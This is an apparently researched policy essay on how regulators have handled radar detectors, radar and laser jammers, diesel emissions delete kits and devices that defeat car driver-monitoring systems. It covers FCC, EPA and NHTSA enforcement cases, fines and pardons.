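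No matching survey shows what happened afterwards. The Maryland State Highway Administration quoted figures of 42% for trucks in Kentucky and 16% in Michigan but dated neither count, so the low Michigan figure can't be credited to the ban. In an undated notice, *Attention Commercial Vehicle Drivers with Radar Detectors*, the Georgia Department of Public Safety says many commercial drivers still use detectors illegally.

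Later counts would also be hard to compare with earlier ones, because researchers found detectors by the radio signals they leaked, and manufacturers were working to hide those signals from the police. A survey might therefore find fewer detectors even if just as many drivers were using them.

The penalties were light enough for some drivers to ignore. In about 2002, Texas bought 101 detector-detectors at $1,500 each, with federal help, for troopers who could stop a truck without suspecting an offence. The Auto Channel's *Truckers beware* (2002), a reprint from the Dallas Morning News, quotes a trucker named Joe Fiorello who planned to keep his detector. He expected to be caught and pay $100 on about one load in ten, or about $10 a trip, and called this "just another cost of business". If the police had also kept a $300 detector each time, the cost would have risen to about $40 a trip. Illinois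 had its own ban on detectors in heavy trucks from January 1993, but officers could seize them only on the second offence, according to the Southeast Missourian (1993).

Manufacturers also treated the rule as unsettled. In the manual for its 1560 detector, Whistler told customers about the federal ban, adding that enforcement varied by state and that efforts to repeal the ban were under way. It referred truckers to RADAR for the latest news.

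The rule was not repealed, and *Radar detectors; use and/or possession* (1993) was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026. TruckCodex's *392.71(a) — Using or equipping a CMV with radar detector*, a compilation of federal inspection data, lists 2,232 violations across 2,020 companies. The latest 25 came from 12 states in less than two weeks of October 2024. Each violation counts towards the company's federal safety score, so employers have a reason to care even when drivers don't mind the fine.

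The ban probably reduced detector use, particularly in large fleets whose managers could check the cabs, but clearly did not end the practice. The size of the effect is unknown.

### Finding a detector by its leak

The signal that gives a radar detector away is a by-product of how it works. Like most radio receivers, it shifts the incoming signal to a lower frequency that is easier to amplify. To do so it generates a steady signal of its own with a component called an oscillator, then mixes the two and works with the difference between their frequencies:

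*f*<sub>difference</sub> = |*f*<sub>oscillator</sub> − *f*<sub>radar</sub>|.

If the police radar transmits at 10.525 GHz and the radar detector's oscillator runs at 11.525 GHz, the rest of the detector only has to handle a signal at the difference, 1 GHz. Some of the oscillator's signal escapes from the case, and a detector-detector is a receiver tuned to the frequency where police expect to find it.

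Ontario's police began using detector-detectors in 1988. Virginia's state troopers received their first eight in 1990. The devices had a range of up to 1,600 feet. The Roanoke Times reported that during a 20-minute demonstration beside Interstate 95, the device picked up a radar detector at least once every minute.

A manufacturer can defeat this method by choosing a different oscillator frequency. In the example above, an oscillator at 11.9 GHz would work just as well if the manufacturer retuned the rest of the receiver to a difference of 1.375 GHz. In the early 1990s BEL-Tronics, a Canadian manufacturer, moved its oscillator to a frequency outside the range of the VG-2, the first police detector-detector, and competitors did the same. Some detectors also switched themselves off when they detected the signal that the VG-2 itself leaked.

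The police got a new device for finding radar detectors, the Spectre, from an Australian company. In late 2004 it could find nearly every detector certified for sale in the United States, but by mid-2008 even cheap detectors could evade it. An improved version followed, and manufacturers responded with detectors that it could find only from a few inches away. The Spectre is no longer in production.

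### When the leak reached satellite dishes

The move to new frequencies caused interference with businesses' satellite terminals. According to the Federal Register notice of a 2002 Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule, some manufacturers had moved their detectors' oscillators into the band from 11.7 to 12.2 GHz, partly to make the detectors harder for police to find. Small satellite terminals at shops and petrol stations receive in that band, and their dishes, only a metre or two across, are mounted near the ground and close to passing cars.

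FCC rules limited radio leakage from many electronic devices to 500 microvolts per metre, measured three metres away. Receivers that tuned only to high frequencies, including radar detectors, were exempt because few consumer products tuned only to those frequencies when the FCC wrote the rules. The FCC's laboratory later tested several radar detectors and measured between 33,000 and 231,000 microvolts per metre in the satellite band, or 66 to 462 times the limit for other devices. In open air, field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so the leakiest detector would still exceed 500 microvolts per metre more than a kilometre away.

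The law already required anyone whose device caused harmful interference to stop using it, but this did little to help satellite companies, which could not identify a car that had disrupted their signal for a few seconds and driven on. The FCC decided that the only reasonable solution was to regulate detectors before they went on sale. It applied the 500-microvolt limit to them in the satellite band and required certification, so a manufacturer's own assurance of compliance was no longer enough. New detectors had to comply within 30 days of the rule's publication, and shops had to stop selling non-compliant ones within 60.

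RADAR had warned that limits across a wide range of frequencies would drive detectors off the market, and it offered voluntary reductions in the satellite band. The FCC made the limit compulsory but applied it only in that band. It expected manufacturers to move their oscillators to other frequencies, and it did not require them to choose ones that the police could detect. Drivers could keep the detectors they already owned, but they still had to stop using them if they caused interference.

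The FCC took nine months from proposal to rule, while the truck ban took more than five years from the first petition. The agency was addressing a harm that could be measured in a laboratory, and it could act on manufacturers and importers without having to find drivers. But the rule was meant to protect satellite users, so its success doesn't show that the same approach would have reduced speeding. An emissions limit strict enough to remove detectors from the market would have restarted the political fight over bans.

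### Other countries' choices

Outside the United States, some governments have legalised radar detectors and others have tightened the law against them. Taiwan began fining drivers with detectors NT$1,200 to NT$2,400 and confiscating the devices in July 1987, then lifted the ban in July 2006. Israel legalised detectors in 2000 and Romania in 2006. Western Australia introduced heavy penalties in October 2020.

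Every Australian state now forbids using a detector on the road. In many places, drivers face fines of about A$200 to A$1,700, up to nine demerit points and loss of the detector. Queensland can fine a driver about A$3,000 for having one in the vehicle, even if it is broken. Demerit points are harder to treat as a business expense than Fiorello's $100, because a driver with enough of them loses the licence. Customs rules still allow people to import detectors, so Australian police face much the same supply problem as police in Virginia.

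France restricted devices that warn drivers of speed cameras without detecting radar. By 2011 many French drivers had satellite-navigation units that gave these warnings, some using reports from other drivers. The government planned to outlaw the warnings, but after protests it reached a settlement with the manufacturers. Since 2012 the devices have been allowed to announce only "danger zones", some of which contain no camera. The zones are 300 metres long in towns, 2 kilometres on other roads and 4 kilometres on motorways.

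A motorway driver at 130 km/h takes nearly two minutes to cross such a zone. A driver who knows the camera's exact position can brake just before it and speed up just after, but one who knows only the zone has to slow down for all of it or risk being caught. Manufacturers kept their customers while the government got slower driving over a longer stretch of road. Conventional radar detectors remained illegal, with a fine of up to €1,500 and the possible loss of six licence points.

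### Phone apps do the same job

Ordinary navigation apps now offer for free the kind of reports that French drivers shared through special devices. In Waze, which Google owns, a driver who sees a police car taps the screen, and the app warns others as they approach. The app doesn't use a radar receiver, so a detector-detector has no leaked signal to find. The warnings work just as well for laser guns, which conventional detectors pick up with almost no useful notice.

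The American truck rule doesn't seem to cover these apps. It defines a radar detector as a device or mechanism that detects microwaves, laser beams or any future technology for measuring speed. The apps detect none of these and only pass on what people have seen. A government also couldn't easily ban the apps entirely, since most people use them for navigation.

Some governments restrict navigation features that warn drivers about speed cameras or police checks. Switzerland bans the use of any satellite-navigation device to locate speed cameras. Since November 2021, French authorities have been able to order apps to hide users' reports around a police check. These orders can last up to two hours for alcohol or drug testing and up to twelve hours for more serious operations such as a manhunt, but they cannot be used for ordinary speed checks.

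American officials mostly tried persuasion. In 2011 four senators asked Apple, Google and the maker of BlackBerry phones to remove apps that revealed drink-driving checkpoints. One of them, Frank Lautenberg, had written the clause that forced the truck rule forward twenty years earlier. BlackBerry's maker agreed, and Apple stopped accepting apps that showed checkpoints the police had not published. In 2019 New York's police department demanded that Google remove checkpoint reports from Waze, but Google kept them.

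Other governments see the warnings as useful. China publishes the locations of its speed cameras and map apps announce them, and in South Korea camera alerts are legal and common. A warning helps a camera slow traffic at a dangerous junction, but it defeats the purpose of a patrol meant to make drivers think they could be caught anywhere.

Free apps have not put detector manufacturers out of business. The apps show only police that other drivers have reported, so someone who drives on empty roads at night may still pay several hundred dollars for a radar detector.

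## Jammers: a stricter law and sellers abroad

Some drivers want more than a warning, and manufacturers have sold them radar jammers, which are meant to stop the police from measuring their speed. American states disagreed about radar detectors, but federal law forbids jammers nationwide. A 1996 FCC notice, "FCC Regulates Radar Transmitters, But Not Radar Detectors", warned that anyone who used a jammer risked a fine, the loss of any FCC licence, or prosecution.

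The law is stricter because a jammer, unlike a detector, makes someone else's receiver fail, and every licensed radio user has an interest in stopping that. The FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to the Testing* (2026) recounts that Congress strengthened the law in 1990 in response to a rise in deliberate interference, especially on amateur and maritime radio. Some offenders had played tapes and whistles over other people's transmissions.

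The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2014) explains that three provisions of the Communications Act apply to jammers. Section 301 forbids transmitting without a licence or other authorisation. Section 302(b) forbids making, importing, selling, advertising for sale, shipping or using equipment that breaks the FCC's technical rules. No consumer jammer can comply, because the FCC will not certify a device whose main purpose is to block authorised signals. Section 333 forbids wilful interference with authorised communications, and an act is wilful if it is deliberate, even if the person meant no harm. The law does not list simple possession as an offence.

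### Rocky Mountain Radar

The American company Rocky Mountain Radar sold a radar jammer called the Spirit II, which it advertised as making a car "electronically invisible" to every police radar band.

A radar gun derives a tone from the echo and reads the car's speed from its pitch. The jammer was supposed to catch the radar beam, add a false tone and reflect the mixture, so that the gun would detect several tones instead of one. The false tone was below 9 kHz, the lowest frequency that FCC rules count as radio. A gun's speed tones are in the same range, since 9 kHz corresponds to about 125 mph in K band. But the reflected wave that carried the false tone was at microwave frequencies, well within the range the FCC rules cover.

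In February 1997 the FCC told the company to stop making and marketing the Spirit II. The company complied but contested the order, arguing that the rules covered only devices that "generate" radio energy and that the Spirit II merely reflected the police signal. A consultant's tests had found no emissions, but the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1997) pointed out that the consultant had tested the device with no radar aimed at it. When a radar beam hit the Spirit II, it used the energy to create and send back a new signal. The company also argued that each state should decide whether to ban the device, which would have made the law on jammers vary by state, as it did for detectors.

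The Tenth Circuit appeals court sided with the FCC in *Rocky Mountain Radar, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* in 1998. Judge McKay wrote that "generate" can ordinarily mean "produce" or "propagate", so the FCC's reading was reasonable. The court did not have to decide whether it was the best reading, because courts then gave agencies wide latitude to interpret their own rules.

Rocky Mountain Radar lost the case but paid no fine. The FCC can normally fine a business it does not otherwise regulate only if the business repeats the conduct after receiving a citation. The company had stopped marketing the Spirit II, so the matter ended there.

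In 2005 the FCC learned that the company had two new products, the RMR-C450 (a combined detector and jammer) and the RMR-S201 (only a jammer). Both had the FCC certification that detectors had needed since 2002. TV Technology's *FCC Issues Fine Over Police Radar Jammer* reports that the company had obtained it by describing the devices as radar detectors, while its marketing also called them radar "scramblers". The FCC tested samples and concluded that they were jammers like the Spirit II. In 2007 it proposed a $25,000 fine, a standard $14,000 plus $11,000 because the company had ignored the earlier ruling. It also warned several retailers that they could be fined up to $11,000 for each violation or each day they kept selling the devices.

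The company refused to pay and sued. In one FCC test, a radar gun had correctly read the speed of a car fitted with one of the jammers, and the company argued that the device was therefore not interfering with the radar. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument and upheld the fine in *Radar Solutions, Ltd. v. The United States Federal Communications Commission* (2010). The company's owner had already admitted that the devices mixed a tone into the police signal and sent it back, which was enough to make them illegal whether or not they fooled the radar. Under the ruling, regulators do not have to prove that a bypass product works, which is useful in a market where customers may be buying fakes.

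Thirteen years passed between the first citation and the 2010 decision. If the company made $100 on each jammer, selling 250 would have covered the fine. Each new model also gave the company more time, because the FCC had to find the product, get samples and test them. The detector label was probably even more valuable, because it turned a rule meant to keep illegal equipment off the market into a source of official approval. The 1998 ruling made the second case easier because it had settled the meaning of "generate", and the FCC won without a trial.

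### Laser jammers

Laser guns created demand for a different kind of jammer, because radar detectors give drivers so little useful notice of them.

A laser gun sends out short pulses of infrared light and times their return. A pulse takes about two millionths of a second to reach a car 1,000 feet away and come back. If the car approaches at 60 mph, it is 29 feet closer a third of a second later, and the round trip is about 60 billionths of a second shorter. The gun calculates the car's speed from a series of these times. A laser jammer detects the pulses and sends back its own infrared light so that the gun can't pick out the true reflections.

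The FCC's rules define radio energy as running from 9,000 hertz to 3 trillion hertz. Police lasers commonly use light with a wavelength of 904 nanometres, which has a frequency of about 330 trillion hertz, more than 100 times the upper limit. A laser jammer therefore does much the same job as a radar jammer without transmitting anything the FCC counts as radio. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates laser products, but its concern is injury to eyes and skin.

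That left the matter to the states, and about a dozen have banned laser jammers. Texas bans making, advertising, selling or using them. California also bans buying or possessing one, and treats having four or more as a more serious offence, which separates dealers from ordinary drivers. In most other states a driver can use one legally, so a seller can sell nationwide from a state with no ban.

Sellers have often described laser jammers as parking sensors or garage-door openers. These descriptions can be partly true, because a device that sends and receives infrared pulses can also measure the distance to a wall. Such labels make it easy to avoid a law that depends on the seller's stated purpose. California's law covers any device "capable of" jamming, whatever its label, but wording that broad could also cover equipment with a legitimate use.

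British prosecutors have used a much older offence, perverting the course of justice. In 2018 a court in northern England jailed a driver for eight months on that charge after he used a laser jammer against police camera vans. The charge did not depend on whether the device counted as radio equipment or on what the seller had called it.

### The largest fine and an absent seller

Phone and satellite-navigation jammers are also easy to order from abroad. C.T.S. Technology, a company in Shenzhen, China, advertised 285 models to American customers. Next TV's *FCC Proposes Fining Signal Jammer $34.9 Million* reported that some were disguised as cigarette packs or paintings. According to FCC (2016), the smallest worked over a few yards and the most powerful could disrupt communications across several blocks. The company's website falsely claimed that the FCC had approved some models.

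FCC staff posing as customers ordered ten jammers and had them delivered to the United States. In June 2014 the FCC proposed a fine equal to the maximum for a continuing marketing violation, multiplied by the number of models:

$122,500 × 285 = $34,912,500.

Kelley Drye's *FCC Proposes Record $34 Million Fine for Marketing Illegal Signal Jammers* notes that the FCC also ordered C.T.S. to name its American buyers. That list could have led investigators to people using jammers, but the company never answered the FCC's notice.

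Lawyers at CommLawBlog supported the FCC's aim but doubted its case against C.T.S. The company had acted in China, where shipping jammers to America might be legal. The clearest offence on American soil was importing the ten devices, which FCC staff had done themselves by ordering them. The lawyers thought the case was even weaker for the 275 models that C.T.S. had advertised but not shipped to the investigators, since a company can't easily hide its website from particular countries.

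The FCC also had trouble delivering the notice. ChrisSmolinski's forum post *$35 million dollar fine for selling cell phone jammers* reproduces most of the order that followed. The Chinese authority responsible for serving foreign legal papers received the documents in March 2015. FCC staff contacted it four times over the next year to ask whether C.T.S. had received them. The authority once gave them the telephone number of someone who spoke only Mandarin and added that the court preferred not to hear from foreign parties directly. The FCC never received confirmation, and in May 2016 it made the full fine final under an international treaty that allows a default judgment after at least six months of reasonable effort.

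There is no public record that C.T.S. ever paid, but the case seems to have had some effect. After the FCC published the proposed fine, one of the company's websites began warning American customers that it would sell jammers only to authorised government agencies, and said its ordering system would reject US addresses. The FCC accepted this as apparent compliance. But C.T.S. was one of many sellers. *Jammer Enforcement Actions at FCC*, on Marcus Spectrum's radio regulation blog, describes dozens of email advertisements received from another jammer company. The FCC had also issued an order to a different Shenzhen firm in 2011, and CommLawBlog's *The FCC has reprised a 2011 Show Cause order* (2015) describes the agency sending that order again four years later through the same treaty process.

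### Fines on users

The FCC can more easily act against people who use jammers in the United States than against sellers abroad, if it can find them. Jason Humphreys of Florida kept a phone jammer behind a seat cover in his car and ran it on his daily commute for 16 to 24 months. He said he wanted to stop other drivers from talking on their phones, which he saw as protecting road safety, but his jammer could also have blocked emergency calls.

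In April 2013, a phone company complained of interference with its towers during the morning and evening rush hours. FCC agents monitored the affected route for three days and traced the signal to a blue Toyota. When sheriff's deputies approached the car, their own radios cut out. The jammer had been running for more than a year, but it was found ten days after the complaint. A jammer has to transmit to work, so investigators can trace its signal.

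The FCC's standard penalties for his three violations came to $22,000. The agency raised each to the maximum of $16,000, for a total of $48,000, because he had used the jammer for so long and had disrupted police radio. He did not respond to the notice, and the FCC made the fine final in 2016. According to CommLawBlog's *FCC to wrongdoers answer your mail* (2016), the agency routinely reduces fines for individuals who show they can't pay, sometimes by 90%.

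Gary Bojczak received a much smaller penalty. He had apparently used a jammer to defeat the tracking device in his employer's vehicle, and in 2012 it interfered with a satellite-navigation system at Newark airport. The FCC initially calculated penalties of $42,500 for his three violations, but CommLawBlog reports that he settled for $2,360 on condition that he not use a jammer for three years.

| Offender | Conduct | Amount | Result |
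|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky Mountain Radar | Sold radar jammers after a court ruling against it | $25,000 | Upheld on appeal in 2010 |
| C.T.S. Technology | Marketed 285 models from China | $34,912,500 | No record of payment |
| Jason Humphreys | Jammed phones on his commute for 16 to 24 months | $48,000 | Made final in 2016 |
| Gary Bojczak | Jammed satellite navigation near an airport | $42,500 before reductions | Settled for $2,360 |

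The FCC fined a commuter nearly twice as much as a manufacturer that had already lost in court. Its formula is based on the number and seriousness of violations and does not start from the seller's profit. Collecting fines is also a problem, even within the United States. In 1999, FCC officials estimated that about 75% of outstanding proposed or assessed penalties of all kinds would go unpaid, according to *FCC's Fees Collection Activities*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

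### Official exemptions

The ban on jamming has never applied to the federal government. The FCC's July 2026 ruling, *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to Development or Operations*, explains that section 333 applies to any "person", a word that courts presume excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. State and local governments count as persons, and in 2014 the FCC reminded police departments and schools that they could not use jammers.

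Congress and the FCC have relaxed that position because of drones. Under the SAFER SKIES Act of 2025, state and local police and prison staff may jam a drone that poses a credible threat. They need federal training and certification, must use equipment from an approved list, and must report each use to the federal government within 48 hours. The July ruling confirmed that officers who follow these rules share the federal government's exemption. sUAS News' *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act* (2026) reported that, on the same day as the ruling, the FCC let manufacturers import and market the listed equipment before the equipment had received the usual authorisation.

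A companion ruling covers private companies that test drone jammers. A company must hold an experimental authorisation, control both the jammer and the equipment being jammed, and avoid causing harmful interference to anyone else. The FCC reasoned that a company jamming its own drone is not causing interference, because interference means "unwanted" energy. AI developers make a similar distinction when they allow approved testers to attack their safeguards.

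The FCC went further on November 19, 2026, when it voted unanimously to let state prisons jam smuggled phones, as Neenan (2026) reported in *FCC Unanimously Approves Prison Jamming Order*. The order treats signals from contraband phones as unauthorised, so section 333 does not protect them. ITIF had objected in its *Letter to FCC Regarding Combating Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2026) that a phone's authorisation should not depend on where someone is using it. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, said nobody had explained how a prison could jam smuggled phones without also blocking legitimate calls, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CTIA Reiterates Opposition to FCC Prison Jamming Plan*.

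The practical objection is stronger, because a jammer blocks both an inmate's phone and a guard's if they use the same frequencies. The exemptions also create lawful American customers for equipment that had almost none outside the federal government. The drone rules limit the risk of diversion by controlling who may operate the equipment and which models they may use.

### What the ban on sales achieved

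The ban gave the FCC real power over domestic sellers, but enforcement was slow. The agency got the Spirit II off the market with a citation, and it could also pressure distributors and shops. Urgent Communications' *FCC takes widespread enforcement action against jamming-equipment retailers* describes orders to 20 online retailers in 12 states to stop selling jammers. In Compliance Magazine's *FCC targets illegal jamming devices sold online* reports that the FCC also told them to identify their suppliers. A retailer that sells other products has little reason to risk daily fines over jammers, but Rocky Mountain Radar specialised in such devices and had much more reason to come back with a new model.

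Sellers overseas mostly avoided the penalties, and much of the legal risk passed to their customers. An American who orders a jammer from abroad is importing it, which is an offence even if the package never arrives. Customs officers can seize the package without finding the seller. The Department of Homeland Security said in June 2025 that seizures of signal jammers had risen by about 830% since 2021. More searches could account for some of that increase, but the seizures still suggest that the ban had not shut off supply from abroad.

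Britain has moved towards punishing possession of jammers. Thieves use them to stop a car from locking or to block its tracker. Using a jammer was already illegal under radio law, but police who found one in a suspect's bag had difficulty bringing a theft charge unless they could connect it to a particular crime. In February 2025 the government introduced a bill that would make it an offence to possess, import, make or supply electronic devices for vehicle theft, with a maximum sentence of five years. People with a legitimate reason would have a defence. The offence would let police act before a theft and without having to reach a foreign manufacturer.

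American regulators have turned to the online marketplaces that connect foreign sellers with buyers. In 2026 the FCC made clear that its marketing rules apply to these platforms and required them, with limited exceptions, to show a product's FCC identification number at the point of sale. According to the FCC, a separate campaign against equipment that the government considers a national security risk led platforms to remove more than 3 million listings. A few large companies can therefore remove listings on a scale that the FCC could not match by pursuing sellers individually, though it is unclear from that figure how many of the listings were for jammers.

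Requiring an identification number should stop sellers who openly offer jammers, since no consumer jammer can get one. It will do less to stop sellers who describe their products falsely. C.T.S. claimed approvals it did not have, and Rocky Mountain Radar's jammers had genuine certification as radar detectors.

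## Emissions delete kits and devices that fool driver monitoring

Radar jammers interfere with police equipment, while the products in two other vehicle markets remove or bypass a control in the buyer's own vehicle. Emissions delete kits strip the pollution controls from diesel trucks. Products in the second market defeat a car's driver monitoring or unlock driver assistance in countries that have not approved it.

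### What a delete kit does

A modern diesel pickup cleans its exhaust in several stages. It feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine to reduce the formation of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that can cause asthma. A filter catches soot, and a catalyst breaks down most of the remaining NOx using an injected liquid called diesel exhaust fluid. Software manages all this, and a diagnostic system turns on the "check engine" light when something fails.

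A delete kit usually combines hardware, such as a hollow pipe that replaces the filter and catalyst, with a "delete tune", a file that reprograms the engine to run without the missing parts and keeps the warning light off. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), which draws on evidence from the agency's investigations, lists the main reasons for buying one as avoiding the cost and time of maintaining the controls, gaining power, improving fuel economy and customising the truck. About half of the deleted trucks in the agency's data were no more than three years old. Many were probably still under warranty, so repair bills are unlikely to be the whole explanation, although owners would still lose the use of their trucks during repairs.

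The Clean Air Act forbids removing or disabling a vehicle's emissions controls. It also forbids making, selling or installing a part if "a principal effect" is to defeat a control and the person knows or should know that buyers will use it that way. This wording rules out some of the loopholes that jammer sellers have used. A tune that defeats a control is illegal even if it also adds horsepower, because defeating the control only has to be one of its principal effects. A harmless label doesn't protect a seller who should know how buyers will use the part. In 2020 the maximum civil penalty was $4,819 for each device sold, and $48,192 for each vehicle that a manufacturer or dealer tampered with.

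### How the EPA counted deleted trucks

The EPA estimated the number of deleted trucks from sales records, counting each delete tune sold as one truck. It did so because sellers generally lock a tune to one truck at a time, and an owner can rarely remove the emissions controls without changing the software.

The estimate covered heavy pickups, weighing 8,500 to 14,000 pounds when loaded, and used sales records for 45 product lines. The agency had manufacturers' records for 18 lines. For the other 27 it had only distributors' records, which it assumed captured 25, 50 or 75% of sales, depending on how many other distributors offered the product. If a distributor had sold 1,000 tunes and the agency assumed a 50% share, it counted 2,000 trucks.

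The records alone showed 352,109 trucks deleted from 2009 through 2019. Adding the estimated missing sales brought the total to 557,478, or about 15% of the diesel pickups in that weight range from model year 2003 or later. The agency then calculated the extra pollution from each group of trucks:

excess NOx = *N* × *M* × (*E*<sub>deleted</sub> − *E*<sub>stock</sub>)

Here *N* is the number of trucks, *M* is the distance each will still travel, and the two *E* terms are emissions per mile with and without the delete. In tests, deleted trucks emitted about 8 to 10 grams of NOx per mile, while a modern truck with working controls emits about 0.2. A truck that goes from 0.2 to 9 grams and has 150,000 miles left will emit an extra 1.3 million grams, or about 1.5 US tons. For all the trucks, the agency estimated 570,000 tons of excess NOx and more than 5,000 tons of soot and other particles over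 their remaining lives.

Removing a more effective control does more harm. Trucks with the newest type of catalyst, which had been the cleanest, made up 37% of the trucks with deleted controls but produced 58% of the excess NOx. Each added as much NOx as about 34 compliant trucks emit.

The EPA warned that this was not a national count. It left out 12 product lines for which the agency had no sales data, as well as partial deletes and larger trucks, all of which would raise the total. But the distributor shares were rough assumptions, and the pollution estimate assumes that no owner ever restores the controls. The lower count of 352,109 trucks is better supported. The same method would not work for uncensored AI models, because anyone can copy them.

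### The campaign against sellers

The EPA concentrated on manufacturers, sellers and repair shops, and encouraged states to deal with truck owners. The EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* reports 172 civil cases in fiscal years 2020 to 2023, with penalties of $55.5 million, or about $323,000 per case. Seventeen criminal cases led to a further $5.6 million in penalties and a total of 54 months of incarceration.

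One of the largest penalties went to Rudy's Performance Parts in North Carolina. Its best-selling product had been another company's delete tuner, the device that loads a tune into a truck. When that company stopped making tuners, Rudy's paid a technician to produce imitations, then spent $850,000 on a laptop with software that let it make them itself. According to the Justice Department's *North Carolina Auto Parts Seller and Its Owner to Pay $10M*, Rudy's sold about 43,900 imitations for about $33 million, or roughly $750 each. In 2024 the company and its owner agreed to pay $3 million in criminal fines and a $7 million civil penalty, which the government based on what they could afford.

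After the first manufacturer left the market, someone else could profit by taking its place. Other sellers only pretended to leave. EPA's *Punch It Performance Clean Air Act Settlement* describes an owner who dissolved a company after an inspection, led the agency to believe he had stopped, and kept selling similar products under another name.

Penalties per sale were also small in two other cases. Meyer Distributing, a large parts wholesaler, agreed in January 2025 to pay $7.4 million for more than 90,000 devices, according to EPA's *Meyer Distributing Clean Air Act Settlement Summary*. Power Performance Enterprises (PPEI), a Louisiana tuning company, and its owner, Kory Willis, agreed to pay $3.1 million in EPA and criminal penalties. Willis said the company had tuned more than 175,000 vehicles, as Lockridge (2026) reported in *Trump Issues More Diesel Emissions Pardons*.

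| Seller | Sales | Penalties | Average per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudy's | Over 250,000 products, as the government alleged | $10 million | $40 |
| Meyer Distributing | Over 90,000 devices | $7.4 million | $82 |
| PPEI | Over 175,000 vehicles tuned, by its owner's count | $3.1 million | $18 |

At the 2020 maximum of $4,819 per device, Meyer could have faced a penalty of about $434 million. The settlement's conditions may have mattered more than the money. Meyer had to destroy its remaining stock, stop giving technical support, refuse warranty claims on devices already sold, and tell known customers that such devices were illegal.

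The EPA called the results of its campaign significant progress, but it measured them in cases and penalties. It has published no count of deleted trucks since the one that ended in 2019, so the campaign's effect on tampering is unknown.

### The retreat from prosecution

Sellers could treat every penalty except prison as a business expense. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months for disabling emissions controls. On January 21, 2026, the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over defeat devices and bring no new ones. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reported that the order could affect more than a dozen pending cases and more than 20 investigations.

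The Clean Air Act makes it a crime to tamper with a monitoring device "required to be maintained" under the act, and prosecutors had applied this to the diagnostic software that detects missing emissions controls. A jury convicted Tracy Coiteux, who owned a repair shop, of eleven felonies in 2024, and the sentence was four years of probation and a $10,000 fine, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *DOJ EPA Clarify Stance on Diesel Vehicles Under the CAA*. Coiteux argued on appeal that the act does not require anyone to maintain the diagnostic software, so tampering with it could only be a civil offence.

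EPA staff lawyers disagreed with Coiteux's argument, writing in an internal memo that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use as well as at the time of sale. Their reading fits the purpose of the act better, since a control that owners may switch off does little to reduce air pollution. The appeals court never decided the question, because the government dismissed the case while the appeal was pending. The department described its new policy as a use of its discretion, so a later administration could reverse it.

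In July, Trump pardoned nine more people in such cases, according to Scripps News' *Trump pardons 11 people, including several for Clean Air Act violations* (2026). On December 3 he pardoned another nine people, including Coiteux and Willis, as well as PPEI itself. The White House blamed the Biden administration for prosecuting the December group. But the first Trump administration had made these devices an enforcement priority, and Hughes (2026), in *President Trump Pardons 9 More Diesel Tuners*, found that most of the July group's cases had run at least partly while Trump was president. A court also ended probation early for Rudy's and cancelled the company's unpaid criminal fines, according to a March announcement by its law firm, Sidley (2026).

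Selling delete kits is still illegal, and civil enforcement has continued. In June 2026 a Canadian wheel and tire distributor and others agreed to pay $700,000, according to Mealey's *Canadian Motor Parts Plaintiffs To Pay U.S. $700K* (2026). Later that month Trump issued a "Freedom to Fix" memorandum on vehicle repairs, but *Freedom to Fix* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, concluded that it changed little. Owners may take emissions equipment apart to repair it if they restore the certified configuration before using the vehicle again, which rules out a delete. The main change is in what a seller risks. A company that earns $33 million from one product has much less to fear if it faces only a civil penalty scaled to its means than if its owner could go to prison.

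### Giving owners less reason to delete

In July 2026 the EPA also proposed to abolish "derates," one of the features that owners dislike, as Wolfe (2026) reported in *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*. In a derate, the software gradually limits the engine's power or speed when a truck runs out of diesel exhaust fluid or its system for using the fluid fails. This pushes the owner to refill the tank or get a repair, but it can also strand a working truck. Fleets were still waiting for the final rule in mid-November, according to Clark (2026) in *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*.

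Without derates, an owner who fears a breakdown would have less reason to buy a delete kit, but also less reason to buy the fluid. Eight environmental groups raised the second point as an objection in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026). They calculated that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without fluid, total NOx emissions between 2027 and 2055 would rise by 2.4 to 4.3 million tons. The 2% is an assumption, but the groups said the EPA had made no estimate of its own. The proposal would reduce demand for delete kits partly by letting owners skip the control for free. A more reliable sensor would reduce the same demand without letting them skip it.

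### Weights on the steering wheel

Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver must stay ready to take over. In 2018 Tesla's cars checked this by sensing the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and warned the driver when they detected none. The Autopilot Buddy, a magnetic device that clamped onto the wheel, imitated the driver's hands and stopped the warnings. It cost $199, according to Digital Trends' *NHTSA nixes Autopilot Buddy, a Tesla attention-detection cheating device*.

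In June 2018 NHTSA ordered the seller to end all American marketing and sales and to certify by June 29 that it had done so. The seller marketed the device as a "nag reduction device" and said it was only for use on closed tracks, although few people would want to use Autopilot there. Car Throttle's *‘Autopilot Cheat’ Device Under Fire From NHTSA* (2018) reported that the company first stopped taking American orders and then listed the product as discontinued.

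The order worked quickly against one small company with one product, but other sellers went on offering similar weights online. Cameras that watch the driver's face were a better solution for carmakers, because a weight on the wheel doesn't change where the driver is looking. General Motors launched its Super Cruise system in 2017 with a camera that tracks the driver's gaze. In 2021 Tesla began using the camera above the rear-view mirror to check for inattention.

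Tesla made the change through a software update, so weights that people had bought years earlier became less useful without anyone having to find the buyers. But the update helped only in cars that already had the camera. The Autopilot Buddy fitted the older Model S and Model X, which did not have one.

### Unlocking driver assistance abroad

Tesla also sells a more advanced system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which still requires an attentive driver. Many countries had not approved it by early 2026, and Tesla's software blocked it there even though the cars had the necessary hardware. A newer type of device, a small module costing about €500, plugs into the car's internal network and sends false signals that unlock FSD. Teslarati reported that these modules enabled navigation, automatic parking and a feature that brings a parked car to its owner.

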